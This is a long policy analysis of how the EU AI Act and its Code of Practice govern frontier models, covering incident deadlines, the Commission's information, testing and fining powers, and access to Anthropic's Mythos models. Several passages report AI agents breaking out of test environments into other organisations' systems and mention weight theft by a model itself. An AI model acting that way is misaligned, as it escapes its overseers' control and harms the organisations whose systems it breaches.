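The Code replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the first report. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has 10 days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

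The first report describes what happened, who was harmed and how the company has responded. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Code's five-day category covers cyber-attacks and the theft of a model's weights, including theft by the model itself. Article 3(49) of the Act mentions neither. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a stolen model until the theft leads to one of the harms the Act lists. This difference between the Code and the Act also matters for agents that break out of a test.

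The Code does not require separate reports of near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company must consider near misses when it assesses risk, and must update its Model Report if a near miss undermines its case for release. It must also mention near misses in an incident report if its monitoring shows a pattern that it can reasonably connect to the incident.

### What reaches the AI Office

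The AI Office receives some of these documents automatically and has to ask for others.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model with systemic risk | Unasked, within two weeks | Article 52 |
| Serious incident reports | Unasked, without undue delay; first report within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Article 55 and the Code |
| Safety and Security Framework | Unasked, within five business days of approval | Code |
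| Model Report | Unasked, by release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report | Code |
| Technical documentation | On request | Article 53 |
| Representative's mandate | On request | Article 54 |
| Detailed account of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Code |
| Records of key risk decisions | On request | Code |

The Office receives most of its unrequested information through the Code. Articles 52 to 55 of the Act set a fixed deadline only for the notice. They require developers to report incidents promptly, but do not mention a framework or a model report. If a company has not signed the Code, the Commission may therefore have to rely much more on formal requests for information under Article 91.

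### Who has signed, and what the others must do

Kroet (2025) reported some 26 early signatories when the Commission announced the first names in August 2025. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- **Based in the United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
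- **Based elsewhere:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta has not signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His second complaint has some basis, since the Code calls for a Model Report and sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyber breaches, and the Act requires neither. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are also not on the list of signatories, though most of the leading American laboratories are.

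A foreign developer that places a model on the Union market is subject to the Act even if it has not signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Articles 53 and 55 require a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

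A developer that has not signed the Code can choose its own methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that they work. In practice, the Commission is likely to end up judging every developer against the Code. A developer that rejects the Code's external evaluations, for example, would need to show that its own tests are just as reliable. It does avoid the Code's fixed timetable, because Article 55 does not say when a provider must demonstrate its alternative means of compliance.

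### No licence, no prior approval

None of these duties gives the AI Office a veto before release. A developer needs no licence to train a model or to offer it in Europe, however dangerous the model may be. It must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, but it does not have to wait for an answer. The Act does require third-party conformity assessment for certain high-risk AI systems under the AI Office's supervision before their providers can sell them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), but it has no equivalent requirement for models.

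A model's availability in the Union means at most that its developer has judged the risks acceptable, with some outside testing if the developer follows the Code. The Commission can examine that judgement, and under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it may well do so only after release. Bertuzzi therefore overstates the protection the law provides when he writes that, at least in theory, Europeans can trust a model available in the Union to be safe.

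The public may see little of the evidence. Articles 52 to 55 contain no general requirement to publish evaluation results. Under Article 53, developers must include these results in their technical documentation, which goes only to authorities that ask for it. Under the Code, a developer publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

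The Act also contains no general duty to pause training, even when a model reaches a particular level of capability. The Code comes closer, since signatories promise to continue developing, offering or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A company that took this seriously might have to stop a training run until it had better safeguards. But the company itself writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

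## What can the Commission force a developer to hand over?

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends the AI Office its risk framework and model reports unprompted. The Commission has to rely on Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 of the Act if it wants more, or if the developer has not signed. These provide for expert warnings, requests for information, tests of a model, restrictions on its sale, and fines. The Commission does not have to use them in that order. For example, it can fine a developer for breaking Article 55 without having tested the model.

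Since 2025, the AI Office has held informal talks with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a point of contact at the developer.

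Once it has informed the Board, which has one representative from each member state, the Commission may use its other powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. Article 90 gives the developer no right to see or answer the alert, so a developer that disagrees must wait until the Commission asks for something.

The panel cannot question a developer directly. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, giving its reasons, but the Commission may decline. An alert about a secretive company may therefore be based largely on published material.

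Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about its provider, and people who work with model providers can report violations through a secure channel the Commission has opened. The Commission can start an inquiry without an alert or a complaint.

### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request the documentation that the provider of a general-purpose model has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect wrongdoing. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

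If the Commission doubts that Larch tested its model properly for hacking ability, it can ask for the test results, the settings Larch used and the names of its outside evaluators. Larch, or its representative in the Union, must reply. Larch's lawyers can submit the answers, but Larch remains responsible for any errors in them.

Larch can object that it is not the provider of a covered model, or that the information is not necessary for the stated purpose. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. It may also be able to refuse to incriminate itself. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot make a company admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies under the AI Act.

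Article 91 contains no exception for foreign secrecy laws. The Code lets a signatory redact information when its national security laws require it, but a formal request might cover the same material. A developer whose own government forbids disclosure could then risk a fine in Europe or a penalty at home. The Commission can fine Larch solely for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

### Testing the model

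Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the Board, on two grounds. The first is to check compliance, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Office does not have to request documents before using it. A frontier developer therefore often cannot object that the Office should have requested documents first, although the developer of a less advanced model can.

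Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, "including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may require:

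- the source code and the model's weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model, which can reveal things its answers do not show;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also tell it to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. A developer that cannot see the tests will find it harder to prepare a model for them. But logs also help a company notice when someone is copying its weights, so it would have good reason to resist a broad request.

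The Commission makes these demands by formal decision, which a developer can challenge in the Union's General Court. The decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it. A developer might argue that Article 92 does not let the Commission demand weights, because weights are not source code. This argument seems weak, because the article gives source code only as an example.

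A developer that refuses access risks a fine, but nothing in Article 92 allows the Commission to take a copy of the model itself.

### Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. If an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

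Article 93 is oddly drafted. Its first measure leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties, so the Commission must evaluate a model before it can obtain a particular safeguard under Article 93. Yet it can ask for withdrawal, a much more drastic step, without an evaluation. A developer asked to withdraw a model that the Commission had not evaluated would have a good argument that a milder measure might have been enough.

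The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. If customers use a model through an interface, withdrawing or recalling it would presumably mean cutting off access in the Union. A recall would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded, since the developer cannot delete their copies.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the Union's market surveillance law. Under that law, an authority must explain its reasons and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure. In urgent cases, it can impose the measure without hearing from the company first. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may open before it requests a measure. The Commission can make the commitments binding and take no further action. If the provider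 refuses a requested measure, the Commission can fine it.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it sees a likely infringement. It can then order interim measures, including one that keeps a model off the market. This is the closest the rules come to a power to stop a release.

The provision on interim measures is the one most likely to fail in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act. One authorises detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the other covers procedures and safeguards for cases that may end in a fine, but neither mentions emergency bans. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure under Article 93, but it does not separately list disobeying an interim measure. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if it requested the restriction under Article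 93 and relied on urgency to shorten the hearing.

### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93;
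- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

All four grounds for a fine under Article 101 have the same ceiling, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article has no lower tier for refusing information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. A developer therefore cannot count on a smaller fine for hiding evidence of a breach than for the breach itself.

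Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

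The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years, so a developer is unlikely to escape a fine by waiting for the time to run out.

### Trade secrets and inspections

*Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of the business information and trade secrets it receives, including source code. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts who work for the Commission must also keep the information confidential.

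These rules limit what the Commission can do with information, but they do not give a developer a general right to withhold it. Larch can keep trade secrets from a software firm in Lisbon that builds on its model, but it cannot cite trade secrecy to refuse the Commission. A better objection would be that the Commission does not need the material or cannot yet store it safely, which could matter a great deal for the weights of a dangerous model.

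The Commission's powers over models do not allow it to search a developer's offices. Articles 91 and 92 cover information and technical access and do not mention premises. The implementing regulation provides for access to hosting infrastructure to evaluate a model, but it does not include a right to enter a data centre.

The rules for AI systems differ from those for models. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal news site, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates a system within its exclusive competence. Because the Office supervises ChatGPT as well as the models inside it, it could in principle inspect an OpenAI office in the Union when investigating the chatbot. OpenAI could object if the inspectors used the visit to search for evidence about its models. Larch has no office in the Union and, if it sells only raw access to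 its model, no system for the Office to investigate.

### What the Commission can compel

Suppose Larch sells one model, Alder, in Europe. It has built a second model, Birch, from a fresh pre-training run and offers it only in Canada.

The Commission has the strongest claim to documents that the Act already requires, such as Alder's technical documentation. Article 91 lists them, and the Commission does not have to explain why it needs each one. Larch cannot defend itself by saying that it never wrote them, because failing to write them is itself an infringement.

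Larch will also have material that it doesn't have to volunteer, including full transcripts of tests on Alder, tests it abandoned, and internal arguments about whether the model was safe to release. The Commission can demand these if they are necessary to assess compliance. That covers a great deal for a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Other material, such as a study of whether customers prefer shorter answers, has a weaker link to compliance.

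The Act is less clear on whether Larch must produce results that do not yet exist. Article 91 refers to information, so Larch can argue that it must hand over what it knows but need not run new experiments. The Commission could respond by testing Alder itself or treating the missing test as a breach of Article 55.

The Commission cannot demand Birch's documentation or evaluate Birch, because its powers apply to the provider of a covered model. But the "any additional information" it can request under Article 91 need not be about Alder alone. If both models' weights are on the same servers and someone has stolen Birch, the theft is relevant to whether Alder is secure. If Larch used Birch to generate Alder's training data or test Alder's safeguards, that is relevant to Alder too. The Commission could ask about these matters, but Larch could refuse a general question about how capable Birch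 is. If Larch sold nothing in Europe, the Commission could not compel it to answer at all.

The Commission must show a link to a covered model, and the disputes over agents that broke out of tests and the software flaws Claude Mythos Preview found depend partly on how close that link must be.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably when the news became public, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, posted about its aims on LinkedIn that weekend.

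Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91, which applies to models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. The provider "shall supply" the information, and it can be fined under Article 101 if it does not. A recipient could argue that the title made its answer voluntary, but that would be a considerable risk.

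The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get and what companies do with their recommendations. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

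Sources disagree on how many companies the Commission wrote to. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than thirty in all, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Swiss financial site cash.ch gives the same total. Virkkunen later gave figures of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. But Mondaq and Nemko Digital both count more than thirty companies in the copyright group alone.

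The lower count is more likely to be right, because it comes from the Commission and roughly matches Virkkunen's figures. The Commission has not published a list of recipients that would settle the count, and it did not at first give their nationalities. Virkkunen has since confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

The Commission sent guidance with the safety requests on how companies should arrange external evaluations. This gave the Commission some influence over a process in which the Code gives it no formal say, at least with companies that wanted to avoid a dispute.

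### Questions about the summer's incidents

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the Union. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such tests.

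OpenAI and Anthropic had each received two requests, and the Commission had their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92, restriction or fine.

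That pace is not unusual. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms in 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year.

### Can the AI Office do the work?

The AI Office may lack the people to use all the access it can demand. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission put the Office's entire staff at more than 125 in 2025, including those who work on research funding and innovation. The Omnibus has since also given the Office many AI systems to supervise.

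Testing a frontier model requires secure computers as well as the time and expertise needed to read documents. In September 2026 the Commission said it was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Until such an environment is ready, the Commission will probably have to test most large models on the developer's own machines. It could still learn a great deal that way, but it would depend on the developer to provide what it promised.

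The Office has brought in Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission has sought contractors for technical work on AI safety, including tests of agents. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators and choose others from a standing list.

The Commission may find it harder to get independent evaluators than skilled ones. When it chooses an evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for the companies that build them. The security firm Irregular, for example, has tested models for Anthropic. The rules do not automatically exclude such firms, but a developer can object to an appointment, and the Commission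 may end it if the objection clearly proves that the evaluator does not meet the criteria.

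## Could the EU compel access to Claude Mythos Preview, or to the flaws it found?

When the Commission first tried to get access to a dangerous frontier model, it did not yet have the power to demand access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. The Commission could only negotiate, and it could not confirm until September that the Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to a Mythos model.

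The Commission could probably insist on testing such a model today if it were on the Union market. But it could not make Anthropic pass on the flaws the model had found, because Union law does not generally require developers to report flaws in other companies' software.

### A release to selected partners

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals could exploit them. About 40 organisations took part at first, including Amazon, Apple and Google, according to *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, a report by the Lithuanian site Diena.lt. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, also lists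 Microsoft, JPMorgan and the security firm CrowdStrike. Anthropic also worked with the US government to test the model and introduce it in sensitive departments, including some responsible for national security.

The only known recipient outside the United States was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The result gave Anthropic's claims some outside support, which mattered because sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, but it does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended company.

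The Commission had no such arrangement. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier did not answer directly.

Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, also asked for ENISA to get access to Mythos. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen that the Union's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools. Anthropic then declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA. It reportedly said the invitation had come at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

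OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the Commission, made the offer in writing and said OpenAI was also contacting member states to help them defend their institutions and infrastructure. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another part of its digital department would use the model. Regnier said of Anthropic, "we're not at a stage where we can speculate on potential access".

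### An invitation, then an American order

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA could not start until it had a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

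Negotiators also had to settle how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used Mythos on them. A company that watches its model search a government network can learn where the network is weak, so the European side had good reason to take precautions, which caused some of the delay.

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The US government intervened three days after Fable 5's release. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes an order to take both models offline worldwide because of a claimed jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, instead describes a restriction on foreign access. In both accounts,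 people in Europe lost the use of both models.

Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI, said on 15 June that the suspension would let Europe reduce its technological dependence (RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026)). But the suspension's immediate effect was to stall ENISA's access. On 1 July the Commission acknowledged that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" after the American export ban. It promised to "intensify" its discussions with the company (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

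The White House later eased its restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could use Mythos. During those weeks, Anthropic might have been legally unable to give ENISA access even if it had wanted to.

### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received that model three months earlier, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg that UK AISI had not received it either.

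By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The AI Act's power to test a model is in Article 92, and the Commission had announced no evaluation under it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless treats ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act at work. It says that Article 55 lets regulators examine models, but that article sets out what providers must do.

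ENISA's access therefore seems to have been voluntary. The threat of the Commission's new powers may still have helped secure it, because they had taken effect less than six weeks earlier and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

Neither side has said which safeguards were active in the version ENISA received. If that version refuses dangerous requests, ENISA would learn how well the safeguards work, but much less about what an attacker could do after getting around them.

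### Why the Commission could only ask

The simplest obstacle was timing, which no longer applies. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them in April even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in every member state. CMS points out that the Commission could have designated the model as one with systemic risk without evaluating it. That would have clarified the model's classification but not given inspectors access to it.

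It was also doubtful whether Mythos Preview was on the Union market. Many Glasswing members have large European workforces, so the answer depends mainly on whether their contracts let staff in the Union use the model. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's exclusion for pre-release research, testing and development. That seems generous to Anthropic, because Glasswing members, like the partners in Larch's preview, were using the model mainly to check their own software.

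The Commission would be in a stronger position with Mythos 5. CEPS describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from the same pre-training run and Anthropic offers Fable 5 in Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat them as one model already on the Union market, even though few organisations can use Mythos 5. The Commission could ask Anthropic whether the two models share a pre-training run. The same argument would apply to Mythos Preview only if it also came from that run.

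Giving access voluntarily could affect whether a model counts as being on the Union market. ENISA has its headquarters in Athens, so one could argue that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 for use in the Union when it gave the agency access. Testing by a public agency is probably not use "in the course of a commercial activity", but a cautious developer might want that confirmed in writing before inviting a European authority to examine an unreleased model.

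The last obstacle was that Europeans wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, as members of Project Glasswing could. An evaluation under Article 92 examines the model itself. The Act still gives public authorities no right to use a model to find weaknesses in their systems, however dangerous it would be to go without it, and no right to the results that other users obtain.

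If another developer released a similar model to selected American partners, the Commission would therefore have to show that the model was on the Union market before it could demand to test it. The Commission could not require the developer to include ENISA among the partners.

### Why early knowledge of a flaw matters

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things its makers did not intend. For example, a program might set aside space for a name of 64 characters but never check the length of what a user enters. An attacker can send a longer name, and the excess can overwrite neighbouring memory with the attacker's instructions. The program may run normally for years before anyone notices the mistake.

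The flaw can be exploited until the maker writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. Until then, someone who knows about the flaw can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. An attacker who learns of it before the maker does can use it to break in.

Publishing a patch puts users who haven't installed it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes minutes, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). In an ENISA survey, 45% of the companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

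Project Glasswing gave its members time to fix their software before others had similar tools. Europeans gained too, since a hospital in Ghent benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. European software makers outside the programme gained less, because they could not use the model to search their own code and depended on others to warn them of any flaws it found there.

### No duty under the AI Act to pass on discoveries

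The duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act concern a provider's own models. They do not require a provider to tell another company about a flaw in that company's software.

The duty to report serious incidents comes closest to requiring disclosure of the flaws. But an event counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). A model that finds a flaw when its developer asks it to has not malfunctioned, and the discovery alone has harmed nobody. If an attacker later used the model to exploit the flaw and wrecked a power station, the provider would have to report the incident, but only after the damage had been done. Even then, the Act would not require the provider to tell the software's maker about the flaw.

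The Code of Practice also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but finding a flaw without exploiting it is not a breach. Such a flaw might affect how a company assesses its model's risks, but the company would not have to report it separately.

The Commission could make a more ambitious argument based on the duty to reduce systemic risks. The Code lists staged access for vetted users among the possible safety measures, and Project Glasswing fits that description well. Article 55 refers to risks "at Union level", so if a model endangered European infrastructure, the Commission could argue that a programme helping mostly American companies did not reduce the danger enough. No court has considered that argument, and a developer could reply that the Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider.

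Under Article 91, the Commission could also ask the provider of a covered model for evidence of the model's hacking ability, including some of the flaws it had found. The Commission would need enough information to judge the provider's risk assessment, but rarely a full list of flaws with instructions for exploiting each one. Flaws that software makers had already patched would often be enough. Because of the limits in Article 78, the Commission could not simply collect every flaw and send it to ENISA for repair.

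### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

Two other Union laws deal with vulnerabilities directly. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, such as routers, phone apps and industrial software. It excludes some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars, as well as free software that nobody supplies commercially.

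Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single European platform, according to Help Net Security. The duty covers foreign manufacturers that sell in the Union, and it also applies to products they put on the market before that date. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission, which excludes most of what a model like Mythos finds. The law's recitals say that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The reporting duty also falls on the product's manufacturer, so Anthropic would have to report an exploited flaw in a Claude app it sold in Europe, but not one in another company's web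 browser.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains that component, even if nobody has exploited the flaw. This could affect some members of Project Glasswing. If Microsoft used a model to find a flaw in a free code library inside one of its products, it would have to tell the library's maintainers. A laboratory that found the same flaw but did not use the library in a product would have no such duty.

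NIS2, the Union's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, sets up a voluntary process for disclosing flaws. Each member state must choose an incident response team, a public body that helps organisations deal with attacks, to act as an intermediary. The team can put the finder of a flaw in touch with the maker and help them agree when to publish it. Finders do not have to contact the team, and those who do can remain anonymous.

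Countries have been slow to develop this route. The number with a national policy on coordinated disclosure rose from 7 to 17 between 2024 and 2026, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), but ten still have none. The Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI proposes changes to how Europe handles vulnerabilities.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

Vliet, a hypothetical firm in Utrecht, sells software that water companies use to run their pumps. In March 2027 a laboratory in Seattle uses an unreleased model to examine industrial software, and the model finds a flaw in Vliet's program.

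| Date in 2027 | What happens | What these laws require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The model finds the flaw. | Nothing. The laboratory may tell Vliet, a response team, ENISA or nobody. |
| 15 March | The laboratory tells Vliet. | Vliet does not have to report the flaw to an authority, because it has no evidence of an attack. |
| 2 April, 9:00 | Vliet learns that criminals have used the flaw to stop pumps in Porto. | Under the Cyber Resilience Act, Vliet must send an early warning by 9:00 on 3 April and a fuller notice by 9:00 on 5 April. It must also inform affected users. |
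| 2 April, 9:00 | The water company in Porto realises that the attack is a significant incident. | Under NIS2, it must warn its national authority or response team within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally send a final report a month later. |
| 20 April | Vliet publishes a patch. | Vliet must send its final report by 4 May. |

Vliet's notices go to the Dutch response team and ENISA at the same time. The Dutch team normally passes the information to its counterparts in countries where Vliet sells the software, though it can delay this for security reasons.

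Nobody has to tell a European authority anything for the first 32 days. For the first two weeks, Vliet does not know about the flaw either, and its customers have no special reason to watch their pumps. This would be the same even if the laboratory told the US government on 2 March. After the attack, the AI Act might require the laboratory to file an incident report if it provided a covered model that helped cause the harm. If the criminals used another company's model to find the flaw, the laboratory would have nothing to report.

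Custom fills part of this gap. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker and wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. Most large software companies expect such reports and have staff to handle them. But a laboratory that finds thousands of flaws at once may need months to check them and identify everyone responsible for the code, even if it intends to tell them all.

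### When the flaw is in a shared standard

A harder case arose in November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers reporting that unreleased Claude models had found a way to solve, in theory, some of the mathematical problems behind two cryptographic standards. These are ML-KEM, which helps computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which provides digital signatures. Cryptographers designed both to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption in use today.

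Anthropic said it could not turn the result into a practical attack on widely used systems. It shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Adevărul's *Anthropic lansează un semnal de alarmă privind posibile vulnerabilități ale criptării avansate* reports that the cryptographers belonged to a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Neither article mentions advance notice to an EU body.

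Anthropic would not have had to give such notice. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of exploited flaws in products, but the possible weakness here was in mathematics that many manufacturers share. There had been no attack, and no serious incident under the AI Act. The models were also unreleased, so it was uncertain whether the AI Act's model rules applied to them.

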